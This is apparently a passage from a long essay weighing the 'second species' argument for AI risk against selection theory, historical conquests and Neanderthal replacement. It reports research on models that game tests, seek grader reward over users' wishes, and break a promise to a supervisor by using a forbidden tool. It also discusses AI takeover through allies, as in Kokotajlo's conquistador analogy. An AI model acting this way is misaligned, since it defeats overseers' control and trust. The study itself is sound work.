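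Carlsmith adds in a footnote that whether this control will be adequate is "a substantially further question", and calls the analogy between evolution and machine learning "somewhat sobering". Evolution is the standard example of a process that selects for one thing and produces creatures that want another. It favoured ancestors who left many descendants, but people use contraception and eat more sugar than is good for them. They inherited drives that once went along with having surviving children, rather than a wish to spread their genes.

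Training can go wrong in a similar way. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives two well-known examples. In a video game, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. A program for diagnosing pneumonia learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray. Each program did well in training, so its score didn't reveal the problem.

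Developers do have an advantage over evolution because they have intentions and can check the result against them. If they suspect that an agent is ignoring the coin, they can move the coin and see what the agent does. But someone has to think of that test, and Carlsmith is most worried about systems that would seek power in unintended ways but look good enough to deploy. A developer under pressure to release a product may also not test carefully. Chimpanzees breeding humans would likewise be in more danger if several rival troops were doing it, each afraid of falling behind.

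### Natural selection among AI systems

Competition of this kind is the basis of a different argument for treating AI as an evolving population. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection may come to shape AI more than any developer's intentions do. Natural selection does not require genes. The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced it to three conditions:

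1. Variation: individuals differ in their traits.
2. Inheritance, which Hendrycks calls retention: later individuals tend to resemble earlier ones.
3. Differential success: some variants spread faster than others.

Competing developers could easily meet all three conditions. Companies, armies and private users want different things from AI, so they will adapt it in different ways and with different restrictions. For example, one company might tell its agents not to break the law, while a less scrupulous one might tell them only not to get caught. New systems resemble old ones because developers modify existing models, imitate their rivals' successes and reuse data and training environments. Hendrycks points out that this resemblance is enough, even if no AI reproduces. Systems that are cheaper, more accurate or better at pleasing customers will spread, while others fall out of use.

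These conditions are so easy to meet that very little follows from them alone. Hendrycks uses web browsers as an example. Browsers vary, and each version resembles the last. Users abandoned Microsoft's Internet Explorer for Google's Chrome, and Microsoft eventually replaced Explorer with a browser built on the same technology as Chrome. Browsers went through selection, but they displaced only other browsers.

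The argument therefore needs a further claim, that selection will favour selfish AI. Hendrycks defines selfishness as behaviour that helps an agent's own traits to spread, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. Male lions that kill other males' cubs are selfish in this sense. An agent willing to break the law when it can get away with it has more options than one that never does, so it will sometimes earn more for its owner. An agent can also win customers by appearing useful when it is not. Companies that keep people in charge of every decision may lose business to companies that do not. So even if some developers make AI that cares about people, others may make less caring systems that outcompete it.

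Given enough time, even a small advantage would let one design of AI agent outnumber the others. Suppose that 1% of AI agents have an unscrupulous design, and that in each round of development their numbers grow 5% faster than those of the other agents. They make up half the population after about 94 rounds. That is most of a century if a round takes a year, but less than two years if it takes a week, which is why Hendrycks stresses the number of generations rather than elapsed time. Fines or bans that turned the 5% advantage into a 5% disadvantage would make the unscrupulous design die out instead.

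The traits that selection favors therefore depend on what people reward and punish. Hendrycks accepts that unprecedented coordination between companies and countries could prevent the competitive struggle. Buyers already punish some selfishness, since few people will keep paying for an agent that cheats them. They have less reason to object when an agent cheats someone else on their behalf, and they cannot punish cheating they do not notice.

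### Rival species or farm animals?

If people do the selecting, AI may be more like a domesticated species than a rival one. Farmers and breeders produced dogs, cows and wheat by choosing which wolves, wild cattle and grasses would have descendants. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes a similar selection of AI agents, in which a training process carries forward the copies whose actions earn rewards, a customer gives the next job to the copy that completed the last one, and a platform cuts off a copy that breaks its rules. Dogs and cows satisfy Lewontin's conditions as well as any wild animal, but in thousands of years of varying, inheriting traits and reproducing at different rates, they have never taken control from their breeders.

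This is a good objection to the idea that selection must produce rivals, but a weaker reason to expect obedience, partly because breeders also get traits they did not select for. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, selecting only for tameness. Within a few generations the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears, curled tails and shorter snouts, as Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) recount in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*. Those traits were harmless, but an AI system might acquire unplanned traits that do harm.

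Belyaev could also tell which foxes were tame, because a fox doesn't know what the breeder is looking for. A sufficiently capable AI may work out what its developers are testing and behave accordingly, in which case they would be selecting for good performance in tests. People also don't judge every action an AI takes in training. *Alignment by Socialization* considers training environments that people designed but do not supervise, where an agent is rewarded for completing the task even when a human judge would have preferred it to stop. The more AI training takes place in such environments, the less it resembles breeding animals for tameness.

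Domesticated animals have also displaced other species. Their owners put cattle and sheep on land where wild animals used to live. Similarly, AI that stayed perfectly obedient could take over work, land and energy from most people for the benefit of its owners. This would still be displacement, but by humans using AI, whereas the second species argument is about humans losing control to the AI itself.

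### What training selects for

Researchers can now measure some of this selection. Developers first train a language model to imitate text and then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a grader (often another program) scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Soubki and colleagues show that traits spread during this process according to an equation that George Price worked out for biological evolution in 1970. For a trait that anyone can judge from the answer itself, it reduces to:

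ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

- s measures how strongly a particular answer shows the trait.
- T is the average of s over all the model's answers, and ΔT is the change in T after a training step.
- ω is how many times as likely that answer is after the step as before it.
- Cov is the covariance, which is positive if answers with more of the trait tend to become more likely.

Suppose that 40% of a model's answers agree with a hint from the user, and that a training step makes those answers 1.3 times as likely and all others 0.8 times as likely. Afterwards, 52% of answers agree with the hint. The rise of 0.12 equals the covariance between agreement and the factor by which an answer's likelihood changes. The calculation only requires agreement to be correlated with reward, so the grader need not reward agreement itself.

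Soubki and colleagues found that a model can learn to repeat users' suggestions even when its reward is correctly specified. They trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that each included a suggested answer. In every run, the grader rewarded correct answers and ignored the suggestions. When the suggestions were right no more than 25% of the time, which is no better than guessing among four options, the model did not learn to follow them. When they were right half the time, one training run in three produced a model that followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. When they were right 75% or 90% of the time, two runs in three did. A model trained without suggestions learned the arithmetic and got 99% of the test questions right.

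The equation accounts for changes between one version of a model and the next. It does not forecast a whole training run, although developers have had some success with related methods. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer could use how common a behaviour was before reinforcement learning, and how much reward it gained compared with the alternatives, to predict how it would change during training. The developer then used filters and changes to the reward to suppress unwanted habits, such as unnecessary formatting. Chimpanzees never had this kind of control over how humans developed, though formatting is an easy target because anybody can see it.

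Højmark and colleagues describe a more worrying trait, which they call reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model acts on what it believes the grader rewards, even when its users or developers want something else. This is hard to detect because, when a good grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that follows the developers. To separate the two, the researchers, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, trained models on invented documents.

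One copy of a model learned from the documents that graders prefer one style of code and users prefer another. A second copy learned the reverse. If the first copy uses the first style in 80% of its programs and the second uses it in 30%, the difference of 50 percentage points measures how strongly the model favors the graders' preferred style over the users'. Comparing the two copies is meant to rule out simpler explanations, such as the documents having made one style more familiar.

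Højmark and colleagues applied the method to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader against users and developers. When the conflict in the documents was between two other authorities, such as users and developers, the difference stayed small. Training had made the model more sensitive to graders in particular, not to authority in general.

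*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) also reports an experiment on honesty. The model promised a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the task.

| | Broke the promise after learning that graders reward finishing the task | Broke the promise after learning that graders reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
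| Late version | 87% | 9% |

The late version already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any of the documents, so the documents about finishing the task hardly changed its behaviour. The documents about honesty made it keep its word nearly every time. A developer who saw only the 9% figure might have thought the model was honest.

Training on a wide variety of tasks may encourage reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations including OpenAI and Anthropic, sets out a mathematical framework for identifying the training pressures that make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training with the same amount of computing favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis using a much simpler model.

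The reason is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose each environment has its own narrow habit that earns full reward only there, while reward-seeking earns full reward everywhere. Each habit starts out 100 times as common as reward-seeking, and each training step multiplies the weight of whatever earned the reward by 1.1. After 100 steps in one environment, both have grown equally, so the habit is still 100 times as common. If the 100 steps are spread evenly over ten environments, each habit is rewarded in only ten of them and grows about 2.6-fold, while reward-seeking grows nearly 14,000-fold and ends up about 50 times as common as each habit.

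*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports that the o3 result did not replicate on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Reward-seeking may need more reinforcement learning than Olmo received, or it may depend on details of how OpenAI trained o3. The o3 versions also lacked the safety training that developers normally add before release. Højmark and colleagues caution that a model may seek reward in some situations and not in others.

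Training can spread good traits as well. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward truthfulness, fairness, awareness of risk and willingness to accept correction in realistic situations from areas such as health and education. OpenAI reports improvements on dozens of tests of aligned behaviour, including outside the areas used in training, and says they persisted under adversarial pressure. This is direct evidence that steering can work beyond the cases developers thought of. The evidence would be stronger if researchers had also ruled out reward-seeking, since a model that had learned to recognise tests of honesty would also do well on them.

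None of these experiments found a model with goals that make it a rival to humans. Agreeing with a user's hint is not a goal, and a model that seeks a grader's approval is not seeking anything that people need. People who control the grader can also influence the model, as the promise-keeping experiment shows. But Højmark and colleagues do not distinguish a model whose final goal is approval from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding modification. The two behave alike as long as someone is grading them. The second kind would have no reason to keep pleasing graders who could no longer affect its other goal.

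Redwood Research suggests that a reward-seeking model might become more like a rival after deployment, when there may be no reward to seek. A model that reflects on this could settle on another goal, or adopt one from an especially ambitious task. To detect such a goal, researchers would have to see a model pursue the same end across unrelated tasks, including when doing so reduced its reward.

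## Does the argument also condemn larger or culturally different human groups?

An argument overgeneralises if its reasoning would also prove things that people know to be false. The evidence about apes and Neanderthals suggests that the second species argument may do this. Humans owe their power over chimpanzees largely to accumulated culture, and in several models modern humans replace the Neanderthals through numbers or culture alone, without being any cleverer. For these cases to support the argument, "more capable" has to cover numbers and culture as well as intelligence. The argument then depends on the broad principle that a group displaces another if it has more people or a more productive culture.

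That principle is not limited to different species, so it should also hold when one group of humans is larger or more productive than another, but it often does not.

Defenders of the argument could restrict "capable" to individual intelligence, but they would lose much of their evidence from apes and Neanderthals. That evidence depends on a broader definition, which also covers the counterexamples.

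### Neighbours, companies and pensioners

In ecologists' equations for competition, a 10% difference in carrying capacity can be enough to eliminate a population that needs the same things as its rival. If these equations applied to countries, neither Luxembourg nor Uruguay should have lasted long. Luxembourg has about 680,000 people, while neighboring Germany has about 84 million, more than 120 times as many. Uruguay has 3.4 million, and neighboring Brazil has 212 million.

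The prediction fits some cases. German armies occupied Luxembourg in 1914 and 1940, and the country regained its independence only because other powers defeated Germany. The United States annexed Hawaii in 1898 and still governs it. But many small states have survived beside much larger ones for generations, and size alone doesn't predict which ones do.

Rory Svarc has made a similar point against pessimists about AI, noting that states often have conflicting goals but do not inevitably destroy one another. In a reply to Svarc and other critics of their work on how humanity might survive AI, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic but see two differences. Peace between states depends partly on deterrence, which requires roughly comparable power, and humans may not be comparable in power to a superintelligent AI. The philosophers also consider risks over thousands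 of years, long enough for states themselves to cause a catastrophe on the scale of extinction.

Luxembourg is a problem for the point about deterrence, since its army of about a thousand soldiers could not stop Germany. It is safe because it has powerful allies, and because Germans can already work, trade and settle there without conquering it. A weak party can be safe beside a strong one if others have the strength and a reason to protect it.

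Corporations are also far more capable than the individuals who deal with them. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replaced "AI system" with "corporation" in a standard case for AI risk. The resulting argument is that corporations pursue goals because doing so is profitable, but it is hard to give them goals that fully match human welfare. A corporation that maximises revenue, for example, may serve people well for a while before it harms them. Corporations can also do more than any one person, so they should gradually gather power and resources until they control the future. Grace agrees that corporations cause real problems, but points out that people don't generally consider them a threat to humanity's existence. If that is because corporations consist of people, or aren't intelligent or coherent enough, then the case for AI risk needs to include these factors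 and show that AI is different.

These explanations are fairly good. Employees can refuse orders, leak documents or resign, and directors need the same air and water as everyone else. AI Impacts adds that people can track whether AI systems are trustworthy and make them compete for users, as companies do for customers. But corporations have not always been easy to control. After the Battle of Plassey in 1757, the British East India Company gained the right to collect taxes in Bengal, and it eventually ruled much of India with its own army. The British government did not take over until 1858.

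*Governments pose larger risks than corporations* replies to Grace that the governments of the United States and China are much more powerful than any company, so the comparison should start with them. This makes the substitution less absurd, because a government with a large nuclear arsenal could kill a substantial part of humanity, and many people consider that an existential risk.

The principle does not hold reliably between majorities and minorities. Swedish speakers are about 5% of Finland's population, yet Swedish is an official language with its own schools and university. In South Africa, a white minority ruled everyone else until 1994. Nazi Germany and its collaborators murdered about six million Jews, but Jews had been just as outnumbered for generations before 1933, so the difference in numbers cannot explain why the genocide happened when it did.

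In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), the economist Robin Hanson points out that working adults could kill all the pensioners and take their property, but don't. He doubts that kindness is the main reason, and gives more weight to legal punishment, social disapproval and the fear that whoever starts one such seizure could be the target of the next. Workers also expect to grow old, when they will want pensions themselves.

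In another sense, the young always displace the old. A century from now, nearly everyone alive today will be dead, and other people will own their houses and run their governments. Hanson's main objection to the fear of AI begins with this kind of displacement.

### Descendants with different values

Hanson starts from three claims that don't involve AI: culture can lead humans to value very different things; values have changed greatly over the past 100,000 years, roughly in step with technology and the economy; and technological and economic change will probably become more than fifty times as fast within about a century. At fifty times the present rate, people would live through a century's worth of change in two years, and might then share the world with more powerful descendants who wanted quite different things.

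In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) used this reasoning against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In Hanson's paraphrase, the book argues that training reveals little about what a mind will want in new conditions, just as it would have been hard to predict from evolution that people would enjoy sucralose or that peacocks would like enormous tails. On this view, nobody can predict what an AI will want once it is powerful, and killing humans would help it achieve most of the things it might want.

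Hanson replies that such arguments "prove way too much", because they apply to any division of future creatures into a small "us" and a large "them" in which both groups change through selection or training. We can't predict what "they" will want, and they will be stronger, so by the same reasoning they will kill us. To be safe, people would have to prevent any large population with changed values from existing, even if its members were their own great-grandchildren.

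Hanson finds this absurd, so he questions the premises. He thinks joy is probably common among possible minds, while the book treats it as rare. He also thinks that training gives some indication of later behaviour, and that people may have a long time to watch AI systems and reward the behaviour they want.

On this view, fear of AI is largely fear of cultural change, made stronger because the creatures look unfamiliar. *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* describes future AIs as literally our descendants, "not co-existing rivals". Hanson explains that DNA is only one means of inheritance in the general theory of selection. But descendants can also be rivals. Gorillas and humans descend from common ancestors, and gorillas still lost control to humans.

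The most obvious reply is that ordinary cultural change doesn't kill everybody. People whose grandchildren reject their religion still have living descendants, and usually die of old age. Hanson answers that violence between human generations can't be ruled out if change becomes fast enough for people with very different values to live at the same time. He hopes older minds could retire on their investments but doesn't think this is assured. His answer suggests that the human future is riskier than most people suppose, without reducing the risk from AI.

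Others say that AI will change faster than human descendants would. Hanson expects human culture to change quickly as well, and questions why clock time should matter rather than the pace of events as the creatures involved experience it. Clock time matters a great deal to the slower group, because even if AI systems experienced a year's worth of events in a day, humans would still need years to raise a child, train a judge or hold two elections.

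A third reply is that shared human nature makes people's desires less pliable than an AI's. Hanson sees much less difference, because culture can change people's desires too. He may be right about values, but shared needs are harder to change. Biological humans a thousand years from now will still want breathable air, drinkable water and land that grows food, so they would have reasons to keep the Earth habitable for humans even if they had no interest in their ancestors' ideals.

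Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (2024), presents Hanson's critique as an accusation of prejudice. People fear future AIs more than future humans because they expect AIs to be more likely to murder and steal, and to have values that would make the future almost worthless. Hanson rejects both expectations, so he regards the extra fear as arbitrary loyalty to one's own group. Carlsmith finds this rejection poorly supported, because developers may train AI to do human jobs without giving it human-like values, and the laws that restrain AI now may not work once it holds most of the hard power.

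Carlsmith takes the part about human descendants more seriously. If human values would drift until the future seemed worthless to us, even after careful reflection, that would be a reason to control the future more, not to worry less about AI. Past changes in values offer some comfort if reason produced them. Aristotle, who defended slavery, might have agreed it was wrong if someone had explained why. But Hanson says reason had little to do with most changes in values, so he can't take the same comfort. Carlsmith still feels uneasy about controlling what later generations will value, and thinks people working on AI should take that unease seriously.

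Hanson accepts part of the second species argument. In the Quillette essay, he thinks AIs could gradually acquire a larger share of wealth if they were more patient or productive, or better protected from theft. Humans might then live comfortably but no longer run civilisation, which would be displacement in the sense of losing control. He mainly disputes that this would be violent, and that it would be unacceptable if AIs had earned their position under the rules people use today.

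### Conquest and independence

Some human groups have displaced others much as the principle predicts. Kokotajlo, in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* (2020), used three early sixteenth-century conquests to challenge the common assumption that an AI starting with few resources in one laboratory would need godlike intelligence to take over the world. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513, usually had about a thousand European soldiers, according to *Cortes, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*.

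The conquistadors' technology helped, but it did not make them invincible. Their early guns took two minutes to reload, so they fought mostly with swords. Many Spaniards in Mexico exchanged their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. They were nearly annihilated more than once. Kokotajlo therefore describes conquest as a partly diplomatic process, in which a small force wins a battle, attracts allies, and uses them to win the next one. By Kokotajlo's account, Indigenous allies made up 98% of Cortés's army.

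These cases support the part of the principle about tools and culture but contradict the part about numbers, because the larger group lost. A principle that counts both as capability needs a way to weigh them against each other, or it will seem to explain whichever side won.

Three successes are also a small and selective sample. Kokotajlo already knew about Cortés and Pizarro, predicted that others had done something similar, and found Afonso after about 20 minutes of searching. When someone at the talk asked about failures, Kokotajlo guessed that half a dozen to a dozen expeditions had wandered around the Americas until many of their members starved.

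Critics also objected that disease accounted for much of the conquerors' success. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520, before the city fell. Kokotajlo replied that Afonso had succeeded without an epidemic, and that the Spaniards would still have faced enormous odds even if their opponents had lost 90% of their strength. If the other side has 10,000 times as many people, losing 90% of them still leaves it with 1,000 times as many. But this calculation only counts people, and a society that has lost its rulers, farmers and officers may be unable to use the people it still has.

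Most of the deaths came after the initial conquests. Historians commonly estimate that the Indigenous population of the Americas fell by around 90% in the century or so after 1492, though they dispute its original size. Epidemics probably killed the most people, and forced labour, hunger and war made the epidemics deadlier. Violence was also widespread. Winter's *Conquest* recounts the Dominican priest Bartolomé de Las Casas's descriptions of massacres in Cuba, Mexico and Peru. The conquerors and their victims belonged to the same species, and many shared a religion after the conquest, but neither prevented the killing.

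Weaker groups have fared better over the longer term. AI Impacts points out that most colonised countries eventually became independent. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today, largely because European empires broke up.

However, counting countries can hide what happened to the people in them. When Mexico and the United States became independent, power passed mostly to the descendants of settlers. Colonised peoples usually regained control where they had remained the majority, as in India and Ghana. Their numbers helped, as did having learned to use the colonisers' weapons, laws and political ideas. European powers had also weakened one another in two world wars.

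Japan avoided colonisation. American warships forced it to open its ports in the 1850s, and within about fifty years it had built the industry and navy that defeated Russia. Japan was far behind in technology in 1853, but it could catch up by learning.

Even conquerors with an advantage did not expand without limit. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk, one participant asked why there had never been a world empire if every victory made the next one easier. Kokotajlo replied that communication becomes harder over long distances and that groups are harder to hold together when outsiders are weak and far away. Another participant estimated that premodern empires usually stopped growing at around 60 million people, and that the Mongol empire reached about 110 million but soon split over the succession. AI systems that could communicate instantly and copy a trusted administrator might not face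 the same limit.

### When people count populations like species

Some political movements use the inference from numbers to make people afraid of migrants. In 2011 the French writer Renaud Camus used the name "Great Replacement" for the claim that immigrants are replacing the native populations of Europe. Many who repeat the claim add a conspiracy theory that elites planned the replacement. The man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019 used the phrase as the title of his manifesto.

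The claim treats ethnic groups as separate species with fixed members, but people marry across groups, and their children may identify with either group, both or neither. Suppose a country has a majority of 90 million people and a minority of 10 million. Half of the minority marry members of the majority, everyone else marries within their own group, and every couple has two children. In the next generation, 5 million children have only minority parents, 10 million have one parent from each group and 85 million have only majority parents.

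The minority has fallen from 10% to 5% if only children with two minority parents count as members, but it has grown to 15% if one minority parent is enough. 95% of children have at least one majority parent. A forecast can therefore show either group growing or shrinking, depending on how the forecaster classifies mixed children. No family has had fewer children because of the other group.

People also change groups without marrying. Migrants' children learn the local language and vote as citizens, and a society can come to accept people it once excluded. Many Americans once regarded Irish and Italian immigrants as outsiders, but few do today. A change in the proportion of people with foreign ancestors is therefore weak evidence of who will control the country, and even weaker evidence of whether anybody will lose land, rights or a livelihood.

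### What protects weaker human groups

The human cases suggest several reasons why a stronger group may not displace a weaker one. Some could also protect people from AI, but others depend on both groups being human.

Human groups have similar abilities, so what one group learns another can learn too. Differences in ability within a society rarely give one group control over the rest. Grace cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence, which is an advantage but doesn't put them in control. No training would let a gorilla run a logging company, and humans may likewise be unable to learn some of the things a very capable AI can do.

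But Grace argues that an AI acting for itself should be compared with humans using the best AI tools, not with unaided humans. An AI that made pictures in 2022 could have been much faster than an artist from 2015, but hardly faster than an artist who also had AI. Access to AI tools protects people most when they have time to consult the tool and can judge its answer, and less in a fast-moving conflict or when the tool might be working against them.

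Human groups also need the same things, which can protect or endanger them. Two peoples who farm the same valley may fight over it, but the winner will keep the land fertile. AI doesn't need farmland for food, so it has less reason to compete for it, but it would also have less to lose from covering it with power stations and data centres.

A weaker group can survive by joining a stronger one that admits outsiders. In 212, the emperor Caracalla extended Roman citizenship to nearly all the free inhabitants of the empire, many of whom descended from people Rome had conquered. Humans cannot join an AI species in this way. The nearest equivalent would be an emulation, a copy of a human brain running on a computer. Hanson thinks emulations could compete with AI for a long time, but nobody has emulated a human brain, and many people would doubt that such a copy was still them.

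Humans and AIs could still be on the same political side. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay argues that AIs may have no more reason to unite than clever people do. Clever people could in principle defeat everyone else, but they have different interests and don't think of themselves as one group. An AI that wanted to organise a revolt would also risk exposure each time it told another AI about the plan.

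That is a good objection to stories in which all AIs act as one, but a divided opponent can still be dangerous. Cortés fought Spanish troops that the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest him, then added them to his own army. Spanish rivals killed Pizarro, but Spain kept Peru. The people of Tlaxcala helped Cortés against the Aztecs and received better treatment than their neighbours, but they also came under Spanish rule. AI systems could similarly compete with one another, each with human allies, while humans as a whole lost control.

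Cappelen and colleagues describe a more hopeful version. Suppose each AI has a 50% chance of having aims compatible with human welfare. With only one powerful AI, humans have an even chance of keeping or losing everything. With many AIs, about half should be friendly, and if they all bargain instead of fighting, the friendly half might get about half the available resources. Most people would prefer that to the gamble with one AI.

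The model assumes that AIs fail independently, which is unlikely for copies of the same AI. Cappelen and colleagues add that AIs might fight, that hostile ones might easily kill everyone despite the friendly ones, and that friendly ones might be weaker because making AI safe reduces its capabilities. Like Luxembourg, humans would rely on allies whose strength they could not match.

Common institutions can help as long as someone enforces them. In 1832 the United States Supreme Court ruled that the state of Georgia had no authority over Cherokee land. Federal troops still drove the Cherokee out in 1838, and about 4,000 of some 16,000 people died. The Cherokee had a written constitution and a newspaper, and had won in court, but they could not make the government obey the ruling. The episode supports Carlsmith's doubt that laws protecting humans would continue to bind AI systems that held most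 of the hard power.

Spanish conquerors in the Americas needed local people to farm, mine and pay tribute, so they kept many local rulers in place and had a reason not to drive everyone off the land. But these people were not free, and forced labour killed many of them. In much of North America, settlers wanted the land more than its inhabitants' labour, so the inhabitants had less to bargain with. AI's dependence on human workers likewise protects people only until automation ends that dependence.

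### A narrower premise

These cases suggest a premise that covers the chimpanzees without condemning Luxembourg:

*If one group is much more capable than another at gaining and keeping control, if the weaker group cannot close that gap or find strong enough allies in time, and if the two groups' aims seriously conflict, then the stronger group will probably displace the weaker one.*

The argument applies only if the capability gap between two groups is wide and lasting, and the groups come into a conflict that the stronger one can win. They can come into conflict without hatred, as loggers and gorillas did.

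| Stronger and weaker group | Was the gap wide? | Did it last? | Did their aims conflict? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans and gorillas | Yes | Yes | Yes, over forest | Loss of habitat and control |
| Britain and India | Yes, in military organisation and later in industry | No | Yes, over taxes and self-rule | Colonial rule, then independence |
| United States and Japan after 1853 | Yes, in industry and weapons | No | Partly, over trade | Unequal treaties, but no conquest |
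| Germany and Luxembourg today | Yes, in size | Yes, but Luxembourg has allies | Very little | Coexistence |
| Workers and pensioners | Yes, in strength and numbers | No, because workers grow old | Partly, over taxes | Coexistence |

The premise fits these cases partly because it was made to fit them. After any encounter, someone can say that the capability gap wasn't wide enough or that the aims didn't conflict. The premise can be used for prediction only if people measure both beforehand. For AI, that means testing whether systems can gain and keep control against resistance from people who also have AI, and whether, when nobody is watching, they pursue aims that conflict with human welfare.

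The danger also depends on how people treat AI systems. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that an AI's desire for power or self-preservation would be more likely to end in catastrophe if people constantly destroyed and replaced AI systems, took what they produced and frustrated most of their goals. In the Quillette essay, Hanson likewise warns against enslaving AIs that could resent it. If they are right, humans could worsen the conflict that the premise depends on.

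Narrowing the premise makes the second species argument harder to support. In the short version, superior ability was enough for dominance. The narrower premise needs separate evidence of conflicting aims and of a gap that humans cannot close, and the examples of gorillas and Neanderthals cannot provide it. This brings the argument much closer to Ngo's version, which already included goals that conflict with what people want.

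Part of Hanson's objection also holds, because the narrower premise applies whether or not the stronger group is made of silicon. If some future humans became vastly more capable through genetic engineering or brain emulation, kept that advantage to themselves and wanted what everyone else needed, the premise predicts that they would displace the rest of us too. Anyone who fears AI for this reason should also fear those humans, unless there is evidence that their aims would conflict less with ours.

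## When would the threatened group see the danger?

One group can be much more capable than another and have conflicting aims long before the weaker group loses anything. To judge how early a threatened group could notice the danger, we can imagine observers among the chimpanzees and the Neanderthals who live as long as necessary, can count, and never forget anything, but don't know the future.

### What the observers could have known

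Two million years ago, a chimpanzee observer would have seen human ancestors walking upright and striking sharp flakes from stones. They might have looked clever, but big cats still preyed on them. Later the handaxe became one of their main tools and changed very little for more than a million years, so anyone extrapolating from that record would have expected their tools to stay much the same.

Several kinds of human existed by 300,000 years ago, and none threatened the chimpanzees' forests. Even 70,000 years ago, *Homo sapiens* was only about as numerous as chimpanzees are now.

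The first strong warning came from other continents. By 10,000 years ago most of the large mammals of Australia and the Americas had died out, often after people arrived, though researchers dispute how much of this was due to hunting. Africa lost fewer species, so an observer who knew only Africa would have missed the warning. The world then had only a few million people, and some were starting to farm. By 1800 it had about a billion, but most lived far from any chimpanzee.

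The western chimpanzee population fell by 80% between 1990 and 2014, or about 6.5% a year, so a chimpanzee born in 1990 could have seen most of the decline by the age of 24. The danger became obvious within one lifetime after being almost invisible for millions of years. Counting the humans near the forest would have given little warning, because the important change was how quickly people everywhere were improving their tools.

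The Neanderthal observer would have had more direct evidence, and most of it would have been reassuring. The early modern humans in the Levant had died out, so an observer 60,000 years ago could have concluded that these newcomers arrived occasionally and always failed. Some of the first groups in Europe also failed, which would have seemed to confirm this until a later group stayed.

The newcomers' failures were weak evidence of safety. In Kolodny and Feldman's chance model, a new band has a 1 in 100 chance of eventually taking over a continent of 100 bands, so ten arrivals will all fail about 90% of the time. An observer who at first thought it equally likely that newcomers had this small chance or none should still, after ten failures, put the probability that they are dangerous at about 47%.

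The number of attempts still to come mattered much more than the number that had failed. The number still to come depended on the population of Africa, which no Neanderthal in Europe could count. Amadei and colleagues put the modern human population at ten to a hundred times the size of the Neanderthal one.

### A replacement too slow to notice

Even a steady replacement can be too slow for anyone to see. Suppose that newcomers have a small advantage, and that their share of the population, p, grows in each generation by:

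s × p × (1 − p)

Here s is the size of the advantage. A value of 0.05 means that newcomers leave about 5% more surviving descendants per generation than the locals do. Growth is slow at first because there are few newcomers to multiply, and slow at the end because few locals are left to replace.

The calculation is easier with odds, p/(1 − p), which grow by about the same factor in every generation. When the newcomers' share rises from 1% to 99%, their odds rise from 1/99 to 99, a 9,801-fold increase. The natural logarithm of 9,801 is about 9.2, so replacement takes about 9.2/s generations. If s is 0.05, replacement takes about 184 generations, or 4,600 years if a generation lasts 25 years.

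| Newcomers' share | Years since they made up 1% | Rise over the next generation, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 1,200 | 0.45 |
| 50% | 2,300 | 1.25 |
| 90% | 3,400 | 0.45 |
| 99% | 4,600 | 0.05 |

After 1,200 years the newcomers make up a tenth of the population, and their share is rising by less than half a percentage point per generation. Someone who met 100 people in a lifetime would meet about ten newcomers, and so would each of their children. An observer would have to sample about 36,000 people in each generation to be reasonably sure that the rise was not due to chance. Kolodny and Feldman cite estimates of 5,000 to 70,000 for the entire Neanderthal population.

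The real replacement of Neanderthals was probably patchier than this. A family that lost its valley to strangers would have noticed. But Neanderthal bands presumably also lost valleys to one another, and nobody could have added up the losses across a continent.

Even an observer who detected a trend would not know its cause. Kolodny and Feldman plotted nine randomly selected runs of their model, in which neither species is better at anything. In many of the runs, the number of modern human bands climbed steadily, especially towards the end. One-way migration pushes the number up. Hindsight also contributes, because anyone who studies a completed replacement is looking at a case in which the newcomers' share reached 100%.

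The cause affects what an observer should expect next. Suppose newcomers hold 30 of 100 territories and no more are coming. If territories change hands at random, the newcomers have a 30% chance of eventually holding all of them. If a newcomer band is 5% more likely than a local one to take over a vacant territory, the chance is about 77%. But if newcomers keep arriving and no locals move the other way, the locals eventually disappear with or without that advantage, so a Neanderthal would not have needed proof that the newcomers were superior to see the danger.

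### Measuring AI as it develops

AI developers know far more about their systems than any Neanderthal knew about Africa. They have dates, test scores and records of what each system did, and some developers publish part of this.

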